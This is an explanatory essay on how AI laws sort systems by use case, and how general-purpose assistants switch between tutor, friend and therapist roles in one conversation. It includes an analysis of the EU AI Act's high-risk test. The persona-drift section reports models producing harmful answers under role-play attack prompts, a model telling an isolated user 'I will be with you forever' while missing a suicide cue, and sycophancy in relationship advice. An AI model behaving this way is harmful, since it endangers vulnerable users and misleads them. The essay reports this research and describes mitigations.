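# Use-case categories in AI rules and general-purpose models that change roles within a conversation

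## What a use-case category is, and how one conversation crosses several

A use-case category groups AI systems by what people use them for, such as tutoring, therapy, companionship or customer service. These categories appear in laws, tests and company reports. Laws attach duties to them, so a therapy product may need a regulator's approval, while a shop's help bot may only have to disclose that it is a machine. Applying such rules requires knowing which category a product belongs to. This is hard with general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because one model can do many different tasks and companies can build it into many products. Within half an hour, a single assistant can explain algebra to a lonely teenager, console them and lead them through a therapy exercise, all in the same app.

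Lawmakers are writing new categories quickly. *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), a survey by the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank, counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. Most of them are built around the term "chatbot", "companion chatbot" or "mental health chatbot".

### Why rules sort by use

The same tool can be nearly harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. In a 2023 white paper on AI regulation, the UK government compared two similar chatbots, one that sorts customer requests for an online clothing retailer and one that forms part of a medical diagnosis. A mistake by the retailer's chatbot delays a refund, but a mistake by the medical one may delay treatment, so the government concluded that the two should not face the same regulation. It was also wary of labeling whole sectors high-risk. Software that spots superficial scratches on machinery may well be part of critical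 infrastructure, yet its mistakes would do little harm, and the burden of a rule that treated every such application as high-risk would outweigh its benefits.

The EU's 2024 AI Act starts from the same idea. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and its *Recital 26* calls for rules that fit "the intensity and scope of the risks". *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, accordingly lists customer-service chatbots with spam filters among the applications that face few or no rules. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), a general-purpose chatbot usually counts as limited risk under the Act and mainly has to disclose that it is an AI, but a language model used for diagnosis or treatment may fall under the much stricter rules for medical devices.

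*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers of task-specific systems start from a task, such as screening tenants or scoring credit, and collect training data for it. Everyone involved knows what the system is for before it exists, so regulators could apply the rules they already had for housing or lending, and testers knew which inputs to try and which answers were right. The developer of a general-purpose model instead trains it to predict missing words. People then use it to write children's stories, draft legal documents or check code, which raise separate concerns about age-appropriate content, client confidentiality and security holes. Wang and colleagues still want regulators to focus on applications and their consequences, but regulators can no longer identify the use from the product alone.

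### Model, system and role

People often use "the AI" to mean either a model or an AI system. The model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. The AI system is the product a person uses, which combines a model with its interface, instructions, memory and filters. The EU AI Act makes this distinction explicit in Recital 97, under which a model becomes a system only when further components, such as a user interface, are added. The distinction is less clear elsewhere. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) found that definitions of "model" are sparse and often merely derive from definitions of "system", which causes practical problems when a law gives separate duties to the makers of each.

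When a chatbot brings up something from last week, it is usually drawing on notes that the system saved and fed back to the model. The company could switch that memory off without changing the model.

A role is the function the system is serving for the user at a given moment, such as tutor, friend or therapist. People judge the same words differently depending on the speaker's role. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who tells a chatbot they feel lonely and depressed and have nobody to talk to. The chatbot replies that it has to change the topic and recommends looking for other resources. This would seem a sensible boundary for a math tutor, but a fault in a mental-health screener in a wellness app, and the user might well complain. A general assistant has no assigned role to determine which judgment applies. Earp and colleagues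 warn that a system combining several roles can leave users unsure which norms it will follow and which they should follow themselves.

A role shift is a change of role within one session, whether the user or the model starts it. A session is one continuous conversation made up of turns, each consisting of one user message and the reply to it. Similar shifts also happen over longer periods. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), a paper on chatbots and mental illness, notes that the boundary between seeking everyday support and riskier uses is blurry, and that one person's use may change over time.

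Three more terms name the parties with legal duties. Under *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, a provider develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. A school that runs its homework help on a commercial assistant is therefore a deployer, but a student who opens the same assistant at home is not. "Operator" has different meanings in European and American law. In the EU Act it covers providers, deployers, importers and several others, while in US chatbot laws it usually means whoever makes the chatbot available to the public.

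### A sample conversation

The following conversation is invented but ordinary. A 16-year-old opens a general-purpose assistant at home one evening. The company that runs the app also trained the model, and markets it for study, writing and everyday questions without mentioning therapy or companionship. The app's memory function is on.

| Turn | What happens | Role of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
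| 1 | The student asks how to factor quadratic expressions. The assistant explains the method. | Tutor |
| 2 | She pastes in her answers to a practice test headed "Algebra II, Grade 11". The assistant marks them and gives her 13 out of 20. | Examiner |
| 3 | She asks what to sign up for next year. The assistant suggests the standard course over the advanced one. | Placement adviser |
| 4 | She says it hardly matters, since she has no friends at school. The assistant sympathizes and asks how long she has felt alone. | Friend |
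| 5 | Since the fall, she answers. The assistant recalls, unasked, that last week she told it about a falling-out with her best friend. | Friend |
| 6 | She describes attacks of shaking and a racing heart, and calls them panic attacks. The assistant explains what panic attacks are and suggests telling a parent or a doctor. | Health adviser |
| 7 | She asks for an exercise that a therapist would use. The assistant leads her through one from cognitive behavioral therapy: write down the frightening thought, list the evidence for and against it, then word a calmer one. | Therapist |
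| 8 | She says she feels better and asks for another quadratic. The assistant sets one. | Tutor |

Some details will matter under one law or another. The student never states her age, though the heading on the test in turn 2 is a strong clue. She never mentions suicide or self-harm, and she knows throughout that she is talking to software. She starts most of the shifts herself, but in turn 5 the assistant deepens the friendly role by bringing up the past. The conversation has no fixed location, so one can read its eight turns under European, Californian or New York law.

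The labels in the right-hand column are already judgments. A reader could label turn 6 "friend" or "search engine" instead, and turn 3 might be just a passing remark from a tutor.

### What a rule can classify

Anyone assigning a conversation to a category first has to choose the unit of classification, which may be a model, a system, a feature, a session or a single message. Much of the difficulty with role shifts depends on this choice.

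Some rules classify the model. The EU AI Act has a class of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", based on whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model in that class at turn 1 is still in it at turn 7, so role shifts pose no problem for the classification. But the class doesn't indicate whether anyone is receiving therapy.

Rules more often classify the whole system, which is difficult when its role shifts within a conversation. California's SB 243, a 2025 law whose text the legislative archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)*, starts by classifying a system as a companion chatbot or not. But only half of the student's turns concern school. To give the whole app one use-based label, somebody must pick its main use, go by its most sensitive use, or rely on the company's description, and these methods can give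 different answers.

A rule can also divide a product into functions, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical products. The FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) defines a function as "a distinct purpose of the product", so software intended to store, transfer and analyze data has three functions. The agency regulates only the functions that meet the legal definition of a medical device, although it may examine how the others affect them. This suits a product whose maker has listed its purposes in advance. It is less clear how to apply it to an assistant that handles the algebra and the therapy exercise with the same model and text box, and takes on the second function only because a user asked for it.

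New York instead divides the product by what its features do. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists design features that operators may not offer to minors if, "at any point" in an interaction, they produce certain results. One is the use of personal matters that the user disclosed in an earlier session, which closely matches turn 5. That test applies equally whether the assistant was acting as tutor or friend when it recalled the falling-out. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in October 2026, as LaCasse reported in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

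How far a label spreads depends on what the rule counts as one interaction. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025) define a "high-risk artificial intelligence interaction" as one that involves, among other things, collecting health data or giving personalized mental-health advice that someone could reasonably rely on for a significant personal decision. The act does not define "interaction." Turns 6 and 7 may make the algebra part of a high-risk interaction if the word covers the whole session, but not if it covers a single exchange. The related disclosure duty applies to people in licensed or state-certified occupations, so it would not apply to the company behind the student's assistant. A licensed counselor who offered clients the same chatbot would have to give written notice before the interaction starts, which could mean before turn 1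 or before turn 6.

The smallest unit is the message. SB 243 requires operators to maintain a protocol that includes referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts or mention self-harm. In principle, such a message would call for the same referral during the practice test as during the therapy exercise, regardless of the model's role.

A single law often uses more than one unit, which can bring back the problem of classifying the whole system. The crisis duty in SB 243 applies to messages, but only those sent to a companion chatbot, so the disputed question of whether the system is a companion chatbot has to be settled first. New York's act makes that test easier to meet by covering almost any generative system that holds an ongoing conversation in natural language, with exceptions for some narrow business and technical tools.

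### What goes into a classification

Whatever the unit being classified, rules draw on six main kinds of evidence. The first is the stated purpose, meaning what the provider says the product is for; the student's assistant is for study, writing and everyday questions. The second is capability. One test in SB 243 is whether a system is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", which could be judged without reading this conversation. The third is observed behavior. Under an earlier New York law on AI companions, as the Future of Privacy Forum summarizes it, relevant behavior includes retaining information across sessions and starting emotional dialogue. The user's belief may also count, and SB 243 requires a notice where a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human. The user's identity, above all age, may count as well. New York's new act calls someone a "covered minor" only when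 the operator has actual knowledge that the user is under 18, and SB 243 reserves certain protections for users whom the operator knows to be minors. The last kind of evidence is the harm done. The EU AI Act counts a malfunction as a "serious incident" if it leads to a death or serious harm to a person's health, among other outcomes, and SB 243 gives a right to sue to anyone who suffers an actual injury from a violation.

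## How often people and models change roles within a session

Lawmakers could treat the student's conversation as an oddity if few people used an assistant the way she does. OpenAI and Anthropic have published large studies of how people use ChatGPT and Claude. The studies give fairly good figures for how common tutoring and emotional conversations are, but they don't report how often one turns into the other.

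### What the usage studies count

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort ChatGPT messages into 24 topics. Tutoring and teaching made up 10.2% of messages, while relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9%. OpenAI later estimated that more than 5% of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health care, including insurance and bills as well as symptoms (Medical Economics, *40 million people now use ChatGPT daily for health questions*, 2026).

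The classifier gave each sampled message a single topic, using up to ten earlier messages as context. The researchers had considered labeling whole conversations, but many people keep a single chat going indefinitely and switch between subjects within it, which suggests that mixed sessions are common.

But a category's share of messages is weak evidence of how often roles change within a session. Suppose every conversation contains ten user messages, and 2% of all messages are personal. Those messages could fill 2% of conversations from start to finish, with no change of role, or appear once each in 20% of conversations, so that one session in five contains a shift. The ChatGPT sample is poorly suited to distinguishing these cases because it averages fewer than one and a half messages per conversation. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a news summary of the study, reports 1.58 million messages from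 over 1.1 million conversations.

OpenAI has continued the series under the name Signals. Its *Signals README* (2026) describes a sample of 100,000 messages a month and the same classification prompts, and its *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the series to September 2026. To protect privacy, OpenAI publishes nothing about individual conversations. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that six months after signing up, users had tried twice as many distinct kinds of task as in their first four weeks, but they may have opened a new chat for each one.

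Anthropic labels whole conversations. For *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), it took about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025, excluded those that mainly produced content such as blog posts or stories, and used a model to identify those driven by emotional or psychological needs. These made up 2.9% of the total, and companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%.

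Conversations in this study could receive several labels because human testers had found it hard to agree on exactly one. According to Anthropic's appendix to the study (2025), users "tended to weave many different types of conversations together". Someone with trouble at work might want advice about a colleague, coaching on how to get ahead and help with possible burnout in one conversation. In every category except sexual roleplay, most conversations also counted as interpersonal advice. Emotional roles therefore clearly overlap, but the labels have no order, so a conversation marked as both coaching and companionship may have moved from one to the other or been both throughout. Anthropic noticed that longer counseling or coaching conversations "occasionally morph into companionship", but gave no rate.

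A follow-up, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), started from 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In roughly 6% of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health and wellness made up 27% of that group and relationships 12%. The newer definition also includes careers and money, so the rise from 2.9% to 6% does not mean that emotional use doubled. The newer study also counts each mixed conversation only under its most prominent topic, which hides the overlap that the earlier study kept.

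The student's conversation would look quite different under each method:

| Data | What gets a label | Labels allowed | Probable record of the student's conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2025 | One user message | One | Up to eight entries, such as tutoring, health and personal reflection, with nothing to connect them |
| Claude, 2025 | The whole conversation | Several | Counseling, perhaps with companionship or interpersonal advice, in no order |
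| Claude, 2026 | The whole conversation | One | Health, or no entry at all if the algebra counts as the main purpose |

A 16-year-old would appear in these data only if she had given a false age, because Signals includes only accounts with a declared age of at least 18, which is also Claude's minimum age. The shares describe adults, and there is no good reason to assume teenagers divide their time between schoolwork and company in the same way.

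Interviews help explain why people take personal troubles to general-purpose chatbots. Data & Society, a US research institute, spent more than a year talking to chatbot users, therapists, developers and others. Oduro (2026) reports in *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* that users turned to general-purpose chatbots when they were alone, often at vulnerable moments, and voiced shame, grief or worries they felt unable to share elsewhere. They generally knew they were not talking to a human. The interviews don't measure how common this behavior is, but they suggest that the friend role in turns 4 and 5 can arise without a companion app or a user who mistakes the chatbot for a human.

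### How the model's manner changes

Companies usually give a model its role in a system prompt, a set of written instructions that comes before the conversation. The model may depart from that role because the user asks for another one, or because the instructions influence it less as the conversation gets longer. Researchers call the second, gradual kind of departure persona drift.

Role-play requests can make models much more likely to give harmful answers. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) gave three open models prompts designed to make them play characters who would comply with harmful requests. Depending on the model, 65.3% to 88.5% of the answers were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the models got the same kind of question without a character. Asking for an exercise that a therapist would use is much milder than these deliberate attacks.

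Drift also happens when nobody is trying to cause it. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-70B, talking to itself, drifted significantly within eight rounds. Li and colleagues suspected that the system prompt carries less weight as more text follows it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews later studies that also found that models followed their instructions less well as conversations got longer.

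The direction of the drift also matters for companion laws. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) tested three models that were told to be cold or sarcastic, in conversations of up to 100 turns. The models drifted back toward their default manner. All three became warmer and more humanlike when told to be cold, and less hostile when told to be sarcastic, though to differing degrees. A homework helper told to stay brisk and impersonal may therefore become friendlier than instructed late in a long session.

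Lu and colleagues also looked for drift inside the models. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions while playing 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the models' activations, the internal numbers that a model computes as it writes. They then subtracted the average activations for the characters from the average for the model's ordinary answers. The resulting direction is the "Assistant Axis", and a reply's position along it indicates how closely the model keeps to its default persona.

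They used this measure to follow staged conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 in each of four areas, with another AI playing the user. The models stayed close to their default while helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. This happened with all three models and with each of the three AIs that played the user.

The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Practical requests tended to bring the model back toward its default. In one case Qwen, which had been playing an insider-trading broker, returned to its normal range after a series of requests for explanations. On this evidence, the student's disclosures in turns 4 to 6 are the sort of message that pulls a model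 away from its default, and her request for another quadratic in turn 8 would probably pull it back.

But the axis does not match use-case categories. "Tutor" sits near the Assistant end for Llama. When the researchers steered base models, which have had no training as assistants, toward that end, the models more often described their job as therapist or consultant. So a model could move from algebra to a therapy exercise, a large change in legal terms, without leaving its default persona. It could also drift far from that persona while its nominal role, such as friend, stayed the same.

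Drift of that kind can be dangerous. In one staged conversation Qwen told an increasingly isolated user, "I will be with you forever", and missed a possible allusion to suicide. Lu and colleagues reran such conversations with a limit on how far the model could move:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here *h* stands for the activations at one layer of the model, *v* for the axis, scaled to length one, and *τ* for the lowest position allowed on the axis. If the activations fall below *τ*, the formula adds just enough of *v* to bring them back up to it. Otherwise it leaves them unchanged. With the limit in place, Qwen still offered sympathy but encouraged the user to connect with other people. On the role-play attacks, the method cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. These results are fairly strong evidence that the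 position on the axis affects behavior and doesn't just reflect the topic. But the users were simulated, and none of the three models was a frontier model or used a reasoning mode.

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, tested newer models on 57 long, real sessions donated by volunteers. The sessions were mostly coding work and had between 28 and 2,484 user turns. The researchers copied a session at various points, told the model to set the task aside, and asked it something personal, such as its favorite programming language. A model may say it has no preferences in a fresh chat but simply answer "Python" after a long session. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how well it kept to the usual assistant manner, and the researchers compared this score with the score after meaningless filler of the same length.

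Of 23 models that received the same long session, 17 scored at least 0.30 points lower than after the filler. In the larger set of sessions, the change was already present at the first checkpoint and shrank slightly afterward. It persisted after compaction, in which the software condenses earlier parts of a conversation to save space. A short reminder that the model was an AI assistant, along with an example of the expected answer format, largely restored the usual manner.

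In a September 2026 extension, Anthropic's Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 shifted less, and OpenAI's GPT-6 hardly shifted at all. An operator that replaces one model with another could therefore change how personal its product becomes without changing its marketing. The size of the effect is uncertain. When Ding and colleagues had five different models judge the sessions, the judges disagreed about whether the average change was positive or negative, but they agreed better on which models shifted more. The study also does not directly replicate Lu and colleagues' work, since it scores what models write, and steering activations along one axis did not reproduce its scores.

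### Small shares of a very large user base

One could still argue that dedicated categories are enough. Personal reflection makes up about 2% of ChatGPT messages, and companionship and roleplay less than 0.5% of Claude conversations. Anthropic cautions that platforms built for companionship or therapy may show very different patterns. A law aimed at those platforms could cover many of the people who rely on chatbots most heavily, and would not affect people who only want help with an essay. Emotional conversations on Claude also give little cause for alarm on average, because users' language usually became slightly more positive by the end. This doesn't show how users felt the next day, but Anthropic found no sign of a general downward spiral.

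These small shares still amount to many messages because ChatGPT has so many users. By mid-2025 people were sending it about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At 1.9%, that is roughly 47 million messages a day about relationships and personal reflection. ChatGPT has grown since then, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts its users at more than 1 billion.

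OpenAI's health estimate allows a rough conversion from messages to people. If the 5% of messages about health come from 40 million people a day, the 1.9% about relationships would come from about 15 million, assuming that people send as many messages a day about relationships as about health. The number would be lower if personal conversations run longer, which seems likely. Even a third of 15 million would be 5 million people a day, most of whom probably opened the product for some other reason.

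A use's share of messages can also understate its share of the risk. Anthropic found sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, in 9% of guidance conversations overall but in 25% of those about relationships. Relationships made up 12% of guidance conversations but, by these figures, about a third of the sycophantic ones. Anthropic trained its next models to reduce this problem, and Opus 4.7's rate in relationship conversations was half that of Opus 4.6.

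Usage shares show that a rule for dedicated apps could leave out millions of people, and that a provider's description of its product is a poor guide to what those people do with it. They don't measure how often conversations go wrong on each kind of product, and the amount of harm the rule would miss depends on that.

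## Classifying by the provider's stated purpose: the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems mainly by how their providers describe them, even though people often use general assistants for other purposes. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, whose providers must manage risks, keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight, among other things. Whether the student's assistant is high-risk depends on what the company wrote about it before she opened the app, and hardly at all on the conversation.

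The most detailed guide to the test is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means, but national authorities will probably use them as a starting point. The Commission took comments until 23 July and, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year. None appears to have been published by early December, so the wording may still change.

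### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Under Article 3(12) of the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use the provider intends for it, including the particular context and conditions of use. The evidence for this is the provider's instructions, advertising, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. A company that advertises an app to schools as an automatic grader therefore can't avoid having it classified as one by calling it a study aid in the manual.

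Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as a use that departs from the intended purpose but results from behavior that one could reasonably expect. Despite the word "misuse", the user need not do anything wrong. If a company intends its assistant only for study and writing, a student who makes an ordinary request for a therapy exercise is misusing it in this sense.

A system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk. Once a system is classified as high-risk, Article 9 requires its provider to also assess the risks of foreseeable misuse. On a plain reading, then, a use that the provider foresees but doesn't intend cannot make the system high-risk.

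The provider has to classify the system before putting it on the market. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission calls the intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether a system falls under the Act's list of high-risk uses. Neither human review of the output nor a role shift makes a difference at this step. The student's assistant has the same classification at turn 7 as at turn 1, because the classification applies to the whole system and the company made it before the conversation began.

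Classifying by stated purpose helps companies because they know their duties before launch and needn't worry that an unusual request from a user will move the product into another class. But what millions of users go on to do with the product doesn't affect its class unless the company changes its materials or an authority disputes the original assessment.

### Two routes to high-risk status

The first route, in Article 6(1), covers products already regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The AI system must be such a product or a safety component of one, and the product must require a conformity assessment by an outside body. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, which reproduces the text as amended in July 2026, includes a new limit on this route. A system that serves only convenience, user assistance or similar ends unrelated to safety is not a safety component,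 unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A study assistant could be classified as high-risk under this route mainly if it counted as a medical device.

The second route, in Article 6(2), covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list is exhaustive, so a system in one of these areas is high-risk only if its purpose includes a listed use. For example, scoring job applicants is on the list, but scheduling their interviews is not.

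Annex III doesn't mention friendship, emotional support or therapy. Article 7 allows the Commission to add uses that pose at least as much risk as those already listed. In judging the risk, the Commission must consider how widely people use such systems, what harm they have already caused, and whether the people affected are vulnerable, for instance because of age. A companion for lonely teenagers might well meet this condition. But Article 7 also requires any new use to fall within one of the eight existing areas, and companionship doesn't obviously belong to any of them. The EU's legislators would probably have to amend the Act to add it.

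### Whether the education entries reach a tutor at home

Point 3 of Annex III lists four uses in education: deciding on admissions or assigning students to institutions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing the level of education that someone should receive, and detecting forbidden behavior during tests. In turn 2 of the sample conversation, the assistant marks a practice test, which looks like the second use. In turn 3, it recommends the standard math course over the advanced one, which looks like the third.

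The European Commission's interpretation of the entries nevertheless excludes most tutoring at home. It limits all four to systems intended for use within, or in the context of, an educational institution. The Commission interprets "institution" broadly, to include private schools, online courses and adult education, but not a student's home.

The Act's wording supports this limit less clearly for learning outcomes than for the other uses. The learning-outcomes entry covers evaluating those outcomes, including when the results are used "to steer the learning process" of people in educational institutions. The reference to institutions could apply only to the steering, in which case the entry would cover evaluation anywhere. The Commission's narrower reading fits the purpose of the education entries better, since they are mainly meant to address decisions that can shape a person's schooling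 and livelihood.

The draft also distinguishes summative from formative evaluation. Summative evaluation leads to a grade or qualification, or closes a unit of study such as a term. Formative evaluation is continuous feedback that helps the student improve. Only systems that contribute to a summative evaluation are high-risk, so the draft excludes tutoring systems that give personalized feedback and systems that adapt the difficulty of the material.

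This exclusion is easier to defend for ordinary feedback than for adaptive teaching in schools. An adaptive system evaluates what a student has learned to choose what comes next, which is very close to the "steering" that the Act mentions. The draft lists recommending remedial or more advanced material as one possible use of an evaluation. A court might therefore include some adaptive school software that the Commission leaves out.

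According to the European Commission, a system that students choose to use for informal learning is not high-risk if their school doesn't require it, unless it leads to a credential recognized by public authorities. For example, a language-learning app that corrects mistakes is not high-risk, but one that awards a recognized certificate could be.

Under this guidance, the assistant's mark of 13 out of 20 isn't a high-risk use. If the company had instead sold the assistant to the student's school for marking tests, and the 13 counted toward her final grade, the system would be high-risk, even with the same model, test and mark. The distinction is sensible, because a wrong mark on a practice test would probably do little harm, while one that counts could keep her out of a course.

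Classifying by stated purpose is harder when a school starts relying on a tool informally. One of the draft's high-risk examples is a learning assistant that mainly gives students feedback but also produces reports that teachers use when deciding on grades. A teacher could create much the same arrangement by asking students to hand in the marks their own chatbots gave them. The provider might never learn of this, and its instructions and advertising would be unchanged.

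The draft's examples also include a near match for Turn 3. A system that recommends courses to students based on their interests and career goals is outside the list, because it helps them decide for themselves and no institution is meant to use it. The student's assistant relied partly on a test result, which makes it look more like a placement test, but the Commission's reason still applies. A placement tool that gives teachers the same recommendation is high-risk, even though they can overrule it.

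### Friendship, distress and therapy

The European Commission states that language-based social companions are "not specifically classified as high-risk", except those intended to recognize emotions from biometric data, such as a user's voice or face on a call. Annex III lists emotion recognition under biometrics.

The exception depends on how the system detects the emotion. According to the draft, inferring emotions from someone's typing rhythm uses biometric data, but inferring them from the typed text does not. The draft's example is the tone of an article, but the same reasoning should apply to a chat message. If the student types that she has no friends, an assistant that recognizes her sadness from those words is outside the entry. If she says the same thing aloud to a system designed to detect sadness in her voice, that system is probably high-risk. A voice mode that only transcribed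 her speech would presumably remain outside the entry.

This may be reasonable as a rule about intrusive sensing, since the Commission doubts that systems can reliably infer emotions from bodies and voices, but it is a poor proxy for companionship. A text-only companion can build a close relationship over months without falling under the entry, while the draft's high-risk examples include a smartwatch that reads its wearer's mood and suggests improvements.

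The entry closest to turn 6, where the student describes panic attacks, covers emergency services and the triage of emergency patients. The draft's examples include a mental-health crisis chatbot that judges how severe and urgent a case is when somebody contacts an emergency service. A general assistant makes a rough judgment of the same kind when it decides whether to suggest a doctor. But the student has not contacted an emergency service, and the company doesn't offer the assistant for triage. Turn 7, the therapy exercise, has no matching entry, although the medical-device route could still apply to it.

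Taking only the uses in the conversation, the test gives the following results:

| Turn | Closest use in Annex III | Result for a typed conversation at home | A change that could make the system high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 8: algebra help | Evaluating learning outcomes | No match; this is learning support | The company offers it to schools for work that counts toward grades |
| 2: marking a practice test | Evaluating learning outcomes | No match; the student chose to use it and the mark doesn't count | The company offers it to schools for graded tests |
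| 3: course advice | Assessing the level of education | No match; the advice is for the student | The company offers it to schools for placing students |
| 4 and 5: friendship | Emotion recognition | No match; the assistant uses only text | The company intends it to read emotions from voice or face |
| 6: panic attacks | Emergency patient triage | No match; no emergency service is involved | The company offers it for crisis triage |
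| 7: therapy exercise | None | No match | Only the product route, if it is a medical device |

Every change in the last column concerns the provider's intended purpose for the system, and the student could have typed the same eight messages in each case.

### The exception for minor tasks

A system whose purpose is on the list can still avoid high-risk status under Article 6(3) if it doesn't materially influence decisions. The provider must intend it to perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of finished human work, detect patterns or deviations in past decisions without replacing human review, or do preparatory work for an assessment.

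The exception would help few schools that use a general assistant for marking. The European Commission's draft exempts a calculator that averages existing grades but treats a system that proposes a grade for a test as high-risk. A system that makes a specific recommendation about a person does more than prepare a decision, even if a human makes the final one.

Article 6(3) is also unavailable to any system that "performs profiling of natural persons", which broadly means processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone's abilities, health, interests or behavior. This wording seems to be about what the system does, but under the draft it also depends partly on whether the provider intends the system to evaluate personal aspects. An assistant that used memories of a student's friendships and test results to judge which course would suit her could well be profiling. That alone wouldn't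 make it high-risk, because the profiling rule applies only to systems whose purpose is already on the Annex III list.

Providers decide for themselves whether the exception applies. They must document their reasons before launch and register the system in an EU database. Market surveillance authorities can review the decision and impose penalties if a provider misclassified its system to avoid the high-risk rules.

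### Paragraph 12 and the general-purpose assistant

So far the test has been whether the roles in the conversation match a listed use. For a general-purpose assistant, paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines may make that test irrelevant. It covers systems that the provider presents as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions". If the provider's materials don't consistently limit the system or exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat the system's intended purpose as including those uses, and the system as high-risk. This applies particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

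A provider has to describe any limits on use clearly and concretely, and keep them consistent across all its materials. Forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning encourage them.

The student's assistant is for "study, writing and everyday questions". "Everyday questions" covers a great deal, though a company could still argue that the purpose is limited. One of the draft's high-risk examples is an application that asks voters about their views and recommends the closest party. A general assistant can easily do this, and it can also rank job applicants for a small employer or mark tests for a teacher. If the company's materials don't rule out such uses, paragraph 12 could make the whole assistant high-risk.

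The assistant in the sample conversation would then be high-risk, the opposite of the result in the table, because someone else might use it to hire a clerk or choose a political party. The student's panic attacks and the therapy exercise would still have no effect on the classification.

High-risk status might still help her indirectly. The company's risk assessment under Article 9 would then have to cover foreseeable misuse, which could include therapy and companionship. Article 9 also requires providers of high-risk systems to consider whether those systems are likely to harm people under 18. A company that had successfully excluded every listed use would have neither duty under this article, even if just as many teenagers confided in its product.

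### The dispute over broad marketing

The argument for paragraph 12 is that providers could otherwise avoid the classification very easily. A company could advertise an assistant for almost any task, show recruiters using it, and disclaim recruitment in terms that few people read. Article 3(12) already counts advertising as evidence of purpose, so the Act offers good support for giving the advertisement at least as much weight as the disclaimer.

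The law firm DLA Piper argues in *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) that the paragraph effectively creates a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk. Providers can rebut it only by clearly excluding high-risk uses in all their documentation, which may be difficult. Many providers openly promote their products for human resources, recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions, all of which touch on Annex III. They would have to stop promoting uses that their customers pay for or accept the high-risk duties.

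For companies that promote recruitment tools, this is roughly what the Act is supposed to do. The objection is stronger for an assistant that its provider promotes for no particular use. The provider's silence about recruitment is weak evidence that it intends that use, and paragraph 12 partly makes up for this by considering whether the use is foreseeable. That fits poorly with Article 3(13), under which a foreseeable use can fall outside the intended purpose. The European Commission itself insists on this distinction two paragraphs earlier.

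The European Commission is more cautious in the draft's employment chapter, where it notes that a system for evaluating business tenders is not high-risk merely because it could in theory evaluate a self-employed person's offer. One can reconcile the two passages, since a tender tool has a stated purpose and a general assistant may not. But then a general assistant's broad description counts toward a high-risk classification, even though the same capability doesn't count toward one for a specialized tool.

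It is also unclear what a provider should do once its system is high-risk by default. The Act's requirements depend on the intended purpose, so the maker of a grading system can test whether it grades accurately and fairly. The maker of a general assistant would have to run similar tests for uses it never chose, perhaps including exam marking, applicant screening and voting advice. Testing for all of these would be expensive, and it isn't obvious which schools' grading standards or which jobs the tests should be based on.

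Disclaimers are the cheaper option, and for the student's assistant they can be reasonable. A company that sells study help to learners can say everywhere that teachers must not use the product for official grades. But paragraph 12 concerns how providers describe their products and does not expressly require them to block an excluded use, so a teacher could still paste in thirty tests and have them marked. An authority might decide that a provider hasn't really excluded a use if its product readily performs it, but the draft gives no clear rule for that case.

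The objection that nearly every general assistant will become high-risk is therefore somewhat overstated, since providers can avoid this by narrowing the purpose stated in their materials. The more serious problem is that they may do so without changing the product. If every major chatbot carried the same careful list of exclusions, the classification would mostly reflect the companies' legal drafting rather than how people used the chatbots.

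### When someone else changes the purpose

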